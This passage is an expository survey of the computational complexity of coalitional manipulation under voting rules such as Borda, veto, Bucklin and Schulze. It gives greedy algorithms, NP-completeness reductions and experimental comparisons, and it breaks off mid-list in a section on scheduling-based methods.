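A polynomial method can still be useless in practice. With five candidates, the number of plans for k manipulators grows roughly as k¹¹⁹, and no computer could check them all for a hundred manipulators. But many plans have the same effect. Under veto, for example, only the last place on each ballot matters, so with three candidates k equal manipulators have k + 1 sensible plans, one for each number of them who rank b last. If the manipulators have different weights, there may be as many as 2ᵏ sensible plans.

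The counting argument applies to every rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, UCM under such a rule can be NP-complete only if the number of candidates is unbounded. A proof that UCM is hard under Borda or IRV therefore does not imply hardness for any fixed number of candidates, such as three.

This makes it harder to judge whether UCM is "purer". The WCM proofs use few candidates and growing weights, while the UCM proofs use weights of 1 and a growing number of candidates. Menton and Singh have a good reason to prefer UCM, since every election has candidates and many have no weights. But a UCM result still describes a rule only under conditions that few real elections meet.

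### Which way a hardness proof carries over

UCM is the special case of WCM in which every weight is 1, so a fast method for WCM would also solve UCM. If UCM is NP-complete under a rule, then WCM is too, as long as both problems allow any number of candidates. Menton and Singh see this as an advantage of studying UCM. They focus on rules under which manipulation is NP-complete even for a coalition of fixed size, such as one or two equal voters. They argue that such a result also covers weighted coalitions and coalitions of any size.

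The converse is false, and veto is a counterexample. A weighted problem can't always be made unweighted by replacing each weighted vote with single votes. This works for fixed votes if the weights are small, because their rankings are already known. It doesn't work for manipulators, because the eight voters who replace a manipulator of weight 8 can vote differently from one another. In the veto example, replacing the weights 8, 2 and 2 with twelve single votes changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

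Because of the counting argument, Menton and Singh's argument extends a UCM hardness proof to WCM only when the number of candidates is unlimited, so it does not establish that WCM is hard with three or four candidates. Manipulating ranked pairs is NP-complete for a single manipulator whose vote counts the same as everyone else's when there are many candidates, but even a large weighted coalition can find its ballots efficiently when there are four or fewer. The WCM results are therefore more useful to a designer choosing a rule for a board of shareholders with three proposals to consider.

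Conitzer and colleagues chose to study weights because most practical elections have few candidates, even when they have many voters, and weights are one way for computational hardness to arise in such elections. They also expected weights to be useful when the voters are software agents that differ widely from one another. Xia and colleagues consider the unweighted problem more natural in most settings, including political elections. Both views can be right because they concern different electorates.

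### Choices that remain when votes are equal

Giving all voters equal weight removes one influence on the complexity result that does not come from the voting rule, but others remain, such as the coalition size k. Manipulating Borda is easy for one voter and NP-complete for two, so a claim that Borda "resists manipulation" in the UCM sense is incomplete without the value of k.

The complexity of manipulation also depends on how ties are broken. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a single manipulator with an unweighted vote, manipulating Borda and Bucklin is easy if ties are broken by choosing one of the tied candidates at random. It becomes NP-hard for both rules if ties are instead broken by drawing a ballot at random and electing the tied candidate it ranks highest. The tie-break can be treated as part of the voting rule, in which case these results concern different rules, but the choice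 between the co-winner and unique-winner versions of UCM is made by whoever poses the problem.

The weighted results can also apply to equal voters when the coalition does not know exactly how the others will vote. Suppose a single manipulator with one ordinary vote knows that some of the other voters belong to groups whose members will all cast the same ballot, but not which ballot each group will cast. A group of 8 then behaves like one voter of weight 8. To find out whether candidate a has any chance of winning, she must determine whether some combination of the groups' ballots elects a, which is the weighted problem with the groups in place of the manipulators.

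Conitzer and colleagues used this idea to prove that a single unweighted voter who is uncertain about the other votes faces an NP-hard problem even with three candidates under Borda, veto, IRV and plurality with runoff, and with four under maximin and Copeland. The proof requires the input to give each group's size as a number instead of listing its members. It also requires all members of a group to vote identically, which is an extreme form of the party loyalty seen in real electorates.

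With unweighted votes, there is a fast method for manipulating Veto when the manipulators know every fixed vote, but no fast method is known for three candidates when the votes are uncertain and come in blocs.

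## Rules under which a coalition can find its votes quickly

The greedy procedure that Bartholdi and colleagues proposed for a single manipulator fills in her ballot from the top down.

1. She puts a first.
2. For the next place, she looks for any remaining candidate who could stand there without stopping a from winning.
3. If she finds one, she writes in the name and moves on to the next place. If nobody fits, she stops, because no ballot of hers can elect a.

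Computer scientists call such a method greedy, because it takes any acceptable option at each step and never changes an earlier choice. Suppose the rule is Borda and the three fixed votes are b > c > a > d, a > b > c > d and c > b > a > d. They give b 7 points, c 6, a 5 and d none. A fourth voter wants a to win alone. If she votes a > b > c > d, then b wins with 9 points to a's 8. The greedy method puts a first, which gives a 8 points, and then fills the other places as follows.

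| Place | Points for it | Totals the remaining candidates would reach | Who can stand there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | b 9, c 8, d 2 | d |
| Third | 1 | b 8, c 7 | c |
| Fourth | 0 | b 7 | b |

The ballot a > d > c > b elects a by 8 points to 7, 7 and 2. If a tie were enough for her, she could rank either c or d second and the other two candidates in either order, since all four of these ballots leave a in first place, alone or tied.

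### Why she never has to go back

The method is correct for every rule that meets four conditions, which Conitzer and Walsh list as follows.

1. A computer can find the winner in polynomial time.
2. The rule gives every candidate a score on every profile.
3. The candidate with the highest score wins.
4. The score is monotone: if voters change their ballots but everyone who stood below candidate x on a ballot still stands below x on it, x's score does not fall.

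Because of monotonicity, the manipulator's ballot affects x's score only through the set of candidates it ranks below x. If two ballots have the same candidates below x in different orders, switching between them cannot lower x's score in either direction, so the score is the same on both. The manipulator therefore knows x's final score as soon as she places x, since all the candidates she has not yet placed will end up below x.

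Monotonicity also explains why an early choice never makes the method miss a ballot that would elect a. Suppose that the method stops with a set U of candidates still unplaced, although some other ballot, P, would elect a. Let u be the member of U who stands highest on P, so that P ranks at least the other members of U below u. If the manipulator puts u in the next free place on her own ballot, only the other members of U are below u, so u's score is no higher than on P. Her ballot ranks a first, so a's score is no lower than on P. Since u does not stop a from winning on P, u does not stop a on her ballot either, so the method could have placed u and should not have stopped.

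With m candidates, the manipulator fills at most m places and tries at most m candidates for each. For fifteen candidates that is at most 225 trials, compared with 1.3 trillion possible ballots. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin all meet the conditions. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that combining scores does not make manipulation harder. A rule that added a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score would be just as easy for one voter to manipulate.

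A coalition can run the greedy method once per member, treating the earlier members' ballots as fixed each time. Under Borda, this sometimes fails for two manipulators who could have made their candidate win. For several other rules, there are fast methods that find winning ballots whenever they exist, whatever the size of the coalition.

### Counting places: plurality, veto and k-approval

Under plurality all k manipulators put a first, and a single count shows whether that is enough.

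Under veto no manipulator should rank a last, so a's number of last places is already known. To win alone, a needs every rival to have at least one more last place than that. The coalition adds up the last places the rivals still lack, and it can make a win if the total is at most k. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) gives an example with three candidates and 100 fixed votes, of which 40 rank a last, 35 rank b last and 25 rank c last. For a to win, b needs 6 more last places and c needs 16 more, so the coalition needs 22 members. The example has exactly 22 manipulators, whose true ranking is a > b > c. If they vote sincerely, they all rank c last and b wins. If six of them rank b last instead, b and c have 41 last places each and a wins with 40.

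Plurality and veto are both cases of k-approval, in which a ballot gives one point to each of its top k candidates. Since k already stands for the size of the coalition, let t be the number of candidates who get a point from each ballot, so that plurality is t = 1 and veto is t = m − 1. Each manipulator votes for a and for the t − 1 rivals who have the fewest points so far. Lin reports that this greedy method is correct for any t, even if t grows with the number of candidates. All t places earn the same amount, so when the coalition has to give points to rivals, it can do no better than to give them to the weakest rivals on each ballot.

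Bribery, in which an outsider may change a limited number of existing ballots, is harder because the briber must also choose whose ballots to change. Lin lists it as NP-complete for t ≥ 3, even when all votes count equally.

### Scoring rules with a few different point values

When places below first differ in value, ranking the most obvious rival last can be a mistake. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor give an example in which a candidate loses three points for last place, two for the place above it, and none for any other place. There are two manipulators, and a tie is enough for their candidate, a. After the fixed votes, b leads a by 4 points, and c and d lead by 3 each. The coalition succeeds only if both members rank b second to last, with one ranking c last and the other d, which removes exactly the 4, 3 and 3 points required. If the first manipulator instead ranks b last because b is furthest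 ahead, and ranks, say, c second to last, then b and c still lead by 1 and d by 3, and the second manipulator can hurt only two of the three.

Their algorithm avoids the mistake by deciding how often each rival should stand in last and second-to-last place before deciding who casts which ballot. Each rival must lose enough points, no rival may appear more than k times in the two places together, and each place must be filled exactly k times. The algorithm goes through the rivals one by one and keeps a table of how many last and second-to-last places the rivals so far could have filled. Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, then guarantees that the coalition can turn these counts into ballots on which no candidate appears twice.

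The table gains a dimension with each additional point value, so the method runs in polynomial time only if the number of values is fixed. For some rules with small point values whose number grows slowly, the method takes slightly more than polynomial time. This supports Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's conjecture that the manipulation problem for some scoring rules is neither in P nor NP-complete.

### Bucklin

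Xia and colleagues showed that the coalition can again count places under Bucklin. All the manipulators rank *a* first, and the coalition then finds the smallest depth *d* at which more than half of all the ballots have *a* among their top *d* places. *a* wins alone only if no rival has a majority at that depth.

If the fixed votes already give some rival enough top-d places for a majority, the coalition fails. Otherwise each rival can take some further top-d places without reaching a majority, up to a limit of k because each of the k manipulators can list a rival only once. After ranking a first, the manipulators have (d − 1)k top-d places left to fill. If the rivals together can take that many, the coalition assigns the places in rotation and a wins. If they cannot, some rival must reach a majority and the coalition fails.

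The fixed votes in the earlier worked election are b > c > a > d, c > b > a > d and b > a > c > d. With two manipulators there are five ballots, and a reaches a majority of three at depth 2. But b is in the top two of all three fixed votes, so it also has a majority at depth 2 and a cannot win alone. With three manipulators there are six ballots, and a reaches the majority of four at depth 2. The manipulators have three second places to fill without giving another candidate a majority. Candidate b already has three top-two places and can take no more, but c can take one and d can take three. If the manipulators all vote a > d > c > b, a wins alone.

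### Runoffs and knockout cups

In plurality with runoff, a coalition may do better by giving some of its first places to a rival. Suppose six fixed votes are a > b > c, five are b > a > c and four are c > b > a, and two manipulators want a to win. If both put a first, a meets b in the runoff and loses 9–8. If both vote c > a > b, then a and c each have six first places and b has five, so b is eliminated and a beats c 11–6.

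Zuckerman and colleagues turn this trick into an algorithm. For each rival g, the algorithm finds the smallest number of manipulators who must put g first for g to reach the runoff, and has the rest put a first. It then checks whether a also reaches the runoff and beats g there. The number must be as small as possible because a ballot with g first also counts for g in the runoff. There are only m − 1 rivals to check. Only the size of the group that puts g first matters when votes are equal, but with weighted votes the coalition would have to find the lightest group that can lift g into the runoff, a problem related to PARTITION.

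In a knockout cup, candidates meet in pairs, the one whom more voters prefer advances, and the last one left wins. Conitzer and colleagues showed that if everyone knows the schedule before voting, a coalition can work through it from the first round to the final, listing at each stage every candidate it could get that far. A candidate x can win a part of the schedule if and only if the coalition can get x through x's half of that part and x, with every manipulator's support, can beat some candidate the coalition could get through the other half.

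If some ballots get x through one half and others get h through the other, the manipulators can achieve both results while all supporting x against h. Each manipulator ranks everyone in x's half above everyone in h's half, and orders the candidates within each half as in the ballots that worked there. The results inside the halves depend only on those orders, so they stay the same.

For example, suppose a plays b, c plays d, and the winners meet in the final. Among seven fixed voters, a leads b by 4–3, c leads d by 4–3, c leads a by 5–2 and d leads a by 4–3. If two manipulators vote a > b > c > d, c reaches the final and beats a by 5–4. If they vote a > b > d > c, d beats c by 5–4, and a then beats d by 5–4 in the final.

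The method is just as fast with weighted votes. Organisers could make the coalition's task harder by drawing the schedule at random only after the vote. The coalition then tries to raise a's chance of winning above a given level, and Conitzer and colleagues found that this problem is NP-complete for weighted votes with seven or more candidates.

### Schulze

Debian, the Wikimedia Foundation and many other organisations have used Schulze's rule. Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) proved in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* that UCM under this rule is in P for any number of manipulators.

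In their argument, a chain's strength is its smallest margin, where the margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Candidate a can win only if no rival has a stronger chain to a than a has to that rival.

They first proved that if a coalition can succeed at all, it can do so with everyone casting the same ballot. Given any successful set of ballots, one can pick a strongest chain from a to each rival so that the chains together form a tree. The candidates can then be listed so that each of these chains runs down the list and the rivals with the strongest chains back to a come first. If all the manipulators cast this list as their ballot, the chains from a get no weaker and the chains back to a get no stronger.

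The coalition therefore needs to find only one ballot. Casting it k times raises one candidate's margin over another by k if the ballot ranks the first above the second, and lowers it by k otherwise. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2018) gives a simpler version of the search. It assigns each rival x a ceiling, a limit on the strength of any chain from x back to a in an election that a wins. All the ceilings start very high, and two rules lower them.

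- **Chains from a.** The ceiling of x can be no higher than the strength of the best chain from a to x that the coalition could create. In working out that strength, a link that leads to y counts for no more than y's own ceiling. If it counted for more, y could reach a through x by a chain stronger than y's ceiling allows.
- **Chains through a neighbour.** Suppose that x's margin over y would exceed x's ceiling even if every manipulator ranked y above x. Then y's ceiling can be no higher than x's, because otherwise x could reach a through y by a chain that is too strong.

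When neither rule changes anything, the algorithm checks whether the margin of any rival x over a, minus k, is above the ceiling for x. If so, a cannot win, because the coalition can lower that margin by at most k. Otherwise the manipulators all rank a first and then the rivals from highest ceiling to lowest, breaking ties by the order of the chains from a.

The thirteen-voter election between Peter, Paul and James illustrates the method. Peter's margin over Paul is 3, Paul's over James is 5 and James's over Peter is 1, and Peter wins. An extra voter wants Paul to tie for first place. She can raise Paul's margin over James to 6, so James's ceiling is 6. The strongest chain she can make from Paul to Peter runs through James and has strength 2, so Peter's ceiling is 2. She can lower Peter's margin over Paul to 2 at most, which equals Peter's ceiling. The ballot built from these ceilings is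 Paul > James > Peter, and it makes Paul and Peter tie. If she ranked Peter above James, the chain through James would have strength 0 and Peter would win alone.

For Paul to win alone, the coalition needs a second member who casts the same ballot. Gaspers and colleagues proved the general result that k manipulators can make a candidate the only winner exactly when k − 1 can make that candidate one of the winners. The same algorithm therefore solves both versions of UCM. An election officer can also run it on a partial count to find out whether the missing ballots could still change the result.

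The 2013 algorithm lowers some ceilings by only two points at a time. This is fast enough when votes are unweighted, because no margin exceeds the number of voters, but weighted votes can produce enormous margins. Müller and Kosub's first rule lowers a ceiling to its new value in one step, and their search takes at most on the order of m⁵ steps regardless of the weights. WCM under Schulze is therefore in P for any number of candidates and manipulators.

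Under plurality, cup and Schulze, if a coalition can succeed, it can do so with all its members casting the same vote, so only its total weight matters. Under veto, Bucklin and plurality with runoff, the members sometimes have to divide their votes among the rivals, and finding those votes becomes hard when voters have weights.

### What the four conditions leave out

Plurality with runoff fails the four conditions but is still easy to manipulate. In the example with two manipulators, a wins if both vote c > a > b, but b wins if both vote a > c > b. No monotone score could produce this result, because b is last in either case, so its score would stay the same, and moving a above c could not lower a's score. With three candidates, IRV is the same rule, so it fails the conditions too.

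The two rules differ when there are more candidates. Under plurality with runoff, the coalition only has to consider who might meet a in the second round. Under IRV, the result can depend on the whole order of elimination. With ten candidates, a has 9 possible opponents in a runoff, but 362,880 orders of elimination leave a until last. The greedy method shows that a problem with many possibilities can still be easy, but under IRV no polynomial-time algorithm works on every election unless P equals NP.

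The second-order Copeland score is not monotone. Reordering two rivals ranked below a can change a's score, so the manipulator cannot compute it until her ballot is complete. Under ranked pairs, the order of two rivals can also affect which results the rule locks in, and so whether a wins.

The conditions also concern only one ballot at a time. Borda, maximin and most versions of Copeland meet all four but become hard to manipulate with two manipulators. Under k-approval and Bucklin, the coalition can assign places in any even rotation because each place uses up the same amount of a rival's allowance. Under Borda, the places use up different amounts, so the two ballots have to be chosen together. Under Copeland and maximin, the manipulators may have to rank two rivals in opposite orders, which never helps them under Schulze.

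## Borda: easy for one manipulator, hard for two

Under Borda the manipulators lose nothing by ranking a first, so they know a's final score before they decide how to fill the other places. With m candidates and k manipulators, a finishes with its points from the fixed votes plus k(m − 1). The gap of a rival x is the number of points that x can still receive from the manipulators without overtaking a:

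gap(x) = s(a) + k(m − 1) − s(x),

where s is a candidate's score from the fixed votes. If a has to win alone, every gap is one point smaller. If any gap is negative, the coalition cannot succeed.

In the first five-voter election, the fixed votes gave a 4 points, b 8, c 6 and d 0. Two manipulators bring a to 10, so the gaps are 2 for b, 4 for c and 10 for d. With only one manipulator, b's gap would be −1.

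### What the gaps can rule out

The manipulators cannot choose how many points they give away. Each ballot gives the m − 1 rivals m − 2 points, m − 3 points and so on down to 0. Call each of these numbers a mark. Any j rivals stand in j different places on a ballot, so together they receive at least 0 + 1 + … + (j − 1) = j(j − 1)/2 points from it, and k times as much from k ballots. These points have to fit into the gaps of the j rivals. The requirement is strictest for the rivals with the smallest gaps, so we sort the gaps upwards as g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … and obtain a necessary condition:

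g₁ + g₂ + … + gⱼ ≥ k · j(j − 1)/2 for every j from 1 to m − 1.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that a manipulation exists. Suppose there is one manipulator and each of three rivals has a gap of 1. The running sums of the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the condition requires at least 0, 1 and 3. But the ballot must give one rival a mark of 2, which exceeds its gap. For a single manipulator, an exact test is just as quick. Each rival receives one mark, so a manipulation exists exactly when the gaps, sorted from smallest to largest, are at least 0, 1, 2 and so on.

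That test does not carry over to two manipulators, because each rival then takes two marks and only their sum matters. With six rivals, the two ballots together contain two copies of each mark from 0 to 5, and the condition requires cumulative sums of 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30.

| Gaps of the six rivals | Sums of the smallest gaps | Can two manipulators make a win? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 3, 6, 9, 16, 23, 30 | no |
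| 3, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 6, 9, 15, 22, 30 | yes |

Both lists meet the condition. In the first, a rival with a gap of 3 cannot take a 4 or a 5, so the three rivals with a gap of 7 have to take both 4s and both 5s. One of them must then take two of these marks, which add up to at least 8. In the second list, the rival with a gap of 8 can take both 4s, and everything else fits:

| Gap of the rival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
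|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on one ballot | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mark on the other | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Each ballot must also be a complete ranking that uses every mark exactly once. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) proves that this requirement adds no difficulty. If the coalition can share out the k copies of every mark so that each rival gets exactly k marks and stays within its gap, it can always arrange those marks into k complete ballots.

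To see why, link each mark to the rivals who hold it, with one link per copy. Every mark and every rival has k links, so any set of marks is linked to at least as many rivals as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can therefore take one mark from each rival so that all the marks taken are different. These marks form one complete ballot, and the same argument gives the remaining k − 1 ballots. The only hard part is therefore dividing the marks, which cannot be split, among the rivals.

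If manipulators could split their votes among several rankings, the marks would be divisible and the gap condition would be exact. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry of Coalition Power*, use inequalities of this kind to study coalitions that want to replace several members of an elected committee. They describe the totals a coalition with divisible ballots could give to a group of candidates as a geometric region bounded by these inequalities.

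They also state that under Borda a coalition can reach every whole-number point of this region with ordinary ballots, which would give a fast exact test. This is false even for one ballot, since the region includes the point where three rivals get one point each, while a ballot must give them 2, 1 and 0. For two ballots, such a test would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The inequalities are therefore necessary for a coalition to succeed, but not sufficient.

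### Two proofs from one number puzzle

In 2010 Borda was the last prominent rule whose UCM complexity was unknown, and Xia and colleagues called it the "glaring exception". In 2011 two teams independently proved that UCM under Borda is NP-complete for two manipulators: Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, and Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*.

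Both teams start from the same puzzle, a special case of numerical matching with target sums. The input is q whole numbers that add up to q(q + 1). The question is whether one can write the numbers 1 to q in two rows, each in any order, so that the columns add up to the given numbers. For the list 3, 4, 5 the answer is yes, with the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3. For the list 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 the answer is no. This second list is the impossible list of gaps from above with 2 added to each number, because the rows of the puzzle start at 1 and the marks start at 0. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved the puzzle NP-complete in 2004, in a paper about scheduling jobs on two machines.

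A row of the puzzle contains each number once, just as a ballot contains each mark once. The reduction must build an election that forces the manipulators to fill in the two rows. Davies and colleagues use q + 3 candidates, so first place is worth q + 2 points. The candidates are a, one "number rival" for each number on the list, a blocker z and a filler f. The fixed votes give each number rival a gap equal to its number, z a gap of 0, and f a gap so large that f can never overtake a.

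1. Both manipulators must rank a first, or a will not catch up with z. Both must rank z last, because z cannot take a single point.
2. This leaves the marks from 1 to q + 1 on each ballot for the q number rivals and f.
3. The least that the number rivals can receive together is the marks 1 to q on both ballots, which add up to q(q + 1). Their gaps also add up to q(q + 1), so they must receive exactly these marks, and f takes the mark q + 1 twice.
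4. Since the total leaves no slack, every number rival receives exactly its own number of points. The marks of the number rivals on the two ballots are the two rows of a solution.

Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives the manipulators their ballots. Here is the election for the list 3, 4, 5, with b, c and d as the number rivals.

| Candidate | Points from the fixed votes | Gap | One manipulator | The other | Total |
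|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 140 | – | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| b | 147 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 150 |
| c | 146 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 150 |
| d | 145 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 150 |
| z | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| f | 112 | 38 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

The manipulators vote a > f > c > d > b > z and a > f > d > b > c > z, and a ties for first place with four rivals. Davies and colleagues produce the required scores with pairs of fixed votes. To raise a candidate u, one voter ranks u first, f second and the others in some order. The other voter ranks those others in reverse order, then u, then f. With six candidates, u gets 6 points from the pair, f gets 4 and everyone else gets 5. Each pair raises u by one point and lowers f by one point relative to the other candidates. Seven pairs for b, six for c, five for d and ten for z give the scores in the table, for a total of 56 fixed votes. For a list of q numbers, the method uses (q + 1)(q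 + 4) pairs, few enough for the reduction to be efficient.

### An election with five voters

Betzler and colleagues obtained the same result with only three fixed votes. They give the q number rivals gaps that add up to q(q − 1), the least that q rivals can receive from two ballots. These rivals must then fill the last q places on both ballots, so the election needs no blocker. It does need many fillers, to leave enough room on three ballots for the right differences in score.

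Each of the three fixed voters ranks a about three quarters of the way down and every number rival in the top quarter. Under Borda, a candidate's score depends only on the sum of its places. The places of the number rivals include terms that only keep two candidates from sharing a place. Betzler and colleagues choose each number rival's places on the second and third ballots so that all these terms cancel against those on the first, and the sum of its three places is a constant plus the gap it needs. The fillers form three equal blocks, which the fixed voters list in rotated orders so that no filler scores much. On the manipulators' ballots the fillers stand between a and the number rivals, in opposite orders on the two ballots, and none of them catches up with a.

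So finding the manipulators' votes is NP-complete in elections with five voters if the number of candidates can grow. The proof turns a list of twelve different numbers into an election with 109 candidates. Betzler and colleagues extend the proof to any larger number of fixed votes. For the unique-winner version, they move candidate a up one place on one fixed ballot.

Three is also the smallest number of fixed votes that can make the problem hard for two manipulators. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020) shows that two manipulators can always make candidate a win, or at least tie for first, against two fixed votes. Each manipulator reverses a different fixed vote and then moves a to the top. A vote and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, and moving a up can only lower the others. Each rival therefore finishes with at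 most 2(m − 1) points, which a receives from the manipulators alone. The same method works whenever there are at least as many manipulators as other voters.

Shen and colleagues then gave one of the two fixed votes a weight w. The manipulators can still always succeed if w is at most 1, but the problem is NP-hard for every fixed w above 1. A vote of weight 2 is the same as two identical votes, so the problem is also NP-hard with three fixed votes, even when two of them are identical. Shen and colleagues conjecture that for coalitions of more than one voter, the problem is hard exactly when the manipulators have less total weight than the fixed voters.

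UCM under Borda is NP-complete when the coalition size k is part of the input, since two manipulators are a special case. This does not settle the problem for a larger fixed k, such as 3. Betzler and colleagues noted in 2011 that their argument would cover every fixed coalition size of two or more if the corresponding puzzle with more rows were also NP-complete. Yu had believed that it was, but died in 2002 without publishing a proof.

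### Which elections the proofs describe

Betzler and colleagues also examined the elections that their proof produces. The number puzzle's hardness follows from that of an older problem, 3-PARTITION, which asks whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. For six numbers that should form two groups with a sum of 40 each, their formulas give an election with 240 number rivals, 160 of whom have the same gap. The construction adds 8 × 160 × 240 = 307,200 fillers to produce these gaps with three fixed votes.

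The gaps also follow a pattern that Betzler and colleagues consider unlikely in realistic elections. The sum of the smallest gaps meets the necessary condition with equality when it covers all 240 number rivals, but there is some slack at almost every earlier point. When equality holds for the j smallest gaps, those j rivals must fill the last j places on every ballot, which splits the problem into two separate parts. If this happens often, every part is small and the problem is easy.

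The problem is also easy when the gaps are large enough. Two manipulators can succeed only if, for every j, the j smallest gaps add up to at least j(j − 1). Betzler and colleagues proved that if they add up to at least 1.5 · j(j − 1) for every j, the manipulators can always succeed, and a simple greedy method finds their ballots. Only elections that meet the first condition but not the second can be hard. Some of these may also be easy, since Gustav Nordh has conjectured that the problem for two manipulators is in P whenever all the gaps are different.

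With few candidates, the problem is easier than the counting argument for equal voters suggested. Betzler and colleagues note that it can be written as an integer program, a set of linear inequalities with whole-number unknowns, which gives a much better bound. The running time is a function of m, possibly a huge one, multiplied by a polynomial whose degree does not depend on m. This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. It is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters unless P equals NP, because it is already NP-hard with five voters.

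Betzler and colleagues also asked whether the problem for two manipulators can be solved faster than by searching all m! rankings. An exact algorithm now solves it in about 4ᵐ steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. With twenty candidates, 4ᵐ is about a trillion, while 20! is more than two million times larger. Shen and colleagues also cite a result by Yang (2015) that the problem for two manipulators is fixed-parameter tractable in the single-peaked width, a measure of how far the ballots are from being single-peaked.

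### One manipulator too many

Zuckerman and colleagues analysed a coalition that runs the greedy method once per member. Under Borda, each manipulator ranks *a* first and then the rivals from lowest current score to highest. The coalition adds ballots until *a* wins.

An example by Davies and colleagues shows how this can waste a vote. The two fixed votes are d > b > c > a and c > d > b > a, which give b 3 points, c 4, d 5 and a none.

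| Ballots counted | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed votes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Greedy: after a > b > c > d | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Greedy: after another a > b > c > d | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Greedy: after a > d > c > b | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Best: after a > c > b > d and a > b > d > c | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The greedy method needs three manipulators, although two are enough for candidate a to tie for first. Its first ballot leaves the three rivals with equal scores. One more ballot brings a to only 6 points, so each rival can gain at most 1 point without passing a, but that ballot must give one of them 2 points.

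Zuckerman and colleagues proved that the greedy method never uses more than one manipulator above the minimum. If it stops after t ballots, t manipulators can succeed, t − 2 cannot, and the only doubtful case is t − 1. UCM under Borda is NP-complete only because of that case. If the greedy method needs 4,000 manipulators in a city election, the smallest sufficient coalition has either 4,000 or 3,999 members, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. With weighted votes the guarantee is similar, but the extra manipulator may need as much weight as the heaviest member of the coalition.

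*New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation* addresses the doubtful case for a coalition that cannot recruit anyone else. Its randomized method keeps k fixed and brings the highest score of any rival within a constant times k√(m log m) points of the lowest possible. If some set of ballots would let candidate a win by a margin of at least that order, the method finds a winning set with high probability.

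### How often simple methods find the minimum

The coalition only has to divide up the marks, so it need not complete one ballot before starting the next. Davies and colleagues used this in two new methods that hand out the marks of all the ballots at once.

- **Largest Fit** goes through the marks from the largest to the smallest. It gives each one to the rival who currently has the lowest score and has not yet received k marks.
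- **Average Fit** divides each rival's remaining gap by the number of marks that the rival still has to take. It picks the rival for whom this average is highest and gives that rival the largest remaining mark that fits.

Both methods find the two-manipulator solution in the example above. Neither has a proven guarantee like that of the greedy method, and Largest Fit can use many more manipulators than necessary. Suppose 720 fixed voters all vote b > c > d > a. Then 720 manipulators who all vote a > d > c > b produce a four-way tie, and both the greedy method and Average Fit find these ballots. Largest Fit needs at least 37 more manipulators.

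To compare the methods, Davies and colleagues generated two sets of elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 fixed votes. The first set used the Impartial Culture model, in which each voter independently draws a ranking uniformly at random. The second used an urn model, in which each ranking drawn goes back into the urn with many copies of itself, so voters tend to agree. They set the number of copies so that the second voter had about a 50% chance of repeating the first voter's ranking.

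They then computed the true minimum number of manipulators with a constraint solver, limited to one hour per election. It finished on 32,502 of 32,679 Impartial Culture elections and on all but one of 31,530 urn elections. The table gives the share of these elections in which each method found the minimum.

| Elections | Greedy | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial Culture, 4 candidates | 94.2% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
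| Impartial Culture, 128 candidates | 65.3% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Impartial Culture, all sizes | 74.9% | 83.0% | 98.7% |
| Urn model, 4 candidates | 93.3% | 66.3% | 100.0% |
| Urn model, 128 candidates | 64.5% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| Urn model, all sizes | 76.3% | 41.7% | 99.7% |

When the greedy method fails to find the minimum, it uses exactly one more manipulator than necessary. With 128 candidates under Impartial Culture, the minimum averaged 9.29 manipulators, compared with 9.63 for the greedy method and 9.31 for Average Fit. Average Fit never used more manipulators than the greedy method in any of these elections, so it was also never more than one above the minimum. Largest Fit used up to 14 too many in the urn elections, where many voters agree, as in the example with 720 identical votes.

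The percentages leave out the 177 Impartial Culture elections that the solver could not finish, which may include the hardest ones. Even if Average Fit had missed the minimum in all of them, its success rate would still have been 98.1%. The solver also found the exact minimum within an hour in more than 99% of the elections, some with 128 candidates. But both models generate votes at random, and random votes are unlikely to produce the finely balanced gaps that the NP-completeness proofs rely on. The tests therefore measure how hard Borda is to manipulate in typical elections from these two models, and they don't rule out rare elections that no fast method can solve.

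### Other scoring rules

A year before the Borda proofs, Xia and colleagues found the first scoring rule for which UCM is NP-complete, again with two manipulators, by designing one for the purpose. For 8K² + 1 candidates, the rule has 2K + 3 different point values, most of which apply to 2K places in a row. The values drop sharply in the middle of the ballot, from 7K to 3K, so both manipulators must rank the rivals who matter in the lower half. Some of these rivals must then receive two small point values that add up to a given total, so the manipulators have to solve a matching puzzle, pairing each number from one list with a number from another.

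The same paper contains their method for divisible votes and its rounded version for ordinary ones. Both treat the coalition's task as a scheduling problem:

- Each rival is a job, and its size is the rival's lead over a after the fixed votes.
- Each place below first is a machine. Its speed is the number of points by which a ballot that ranks a first and a rival in that place reduces the rival's lead.
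- One manipulator's ballot is one unit of time, during which each machine works on one job.

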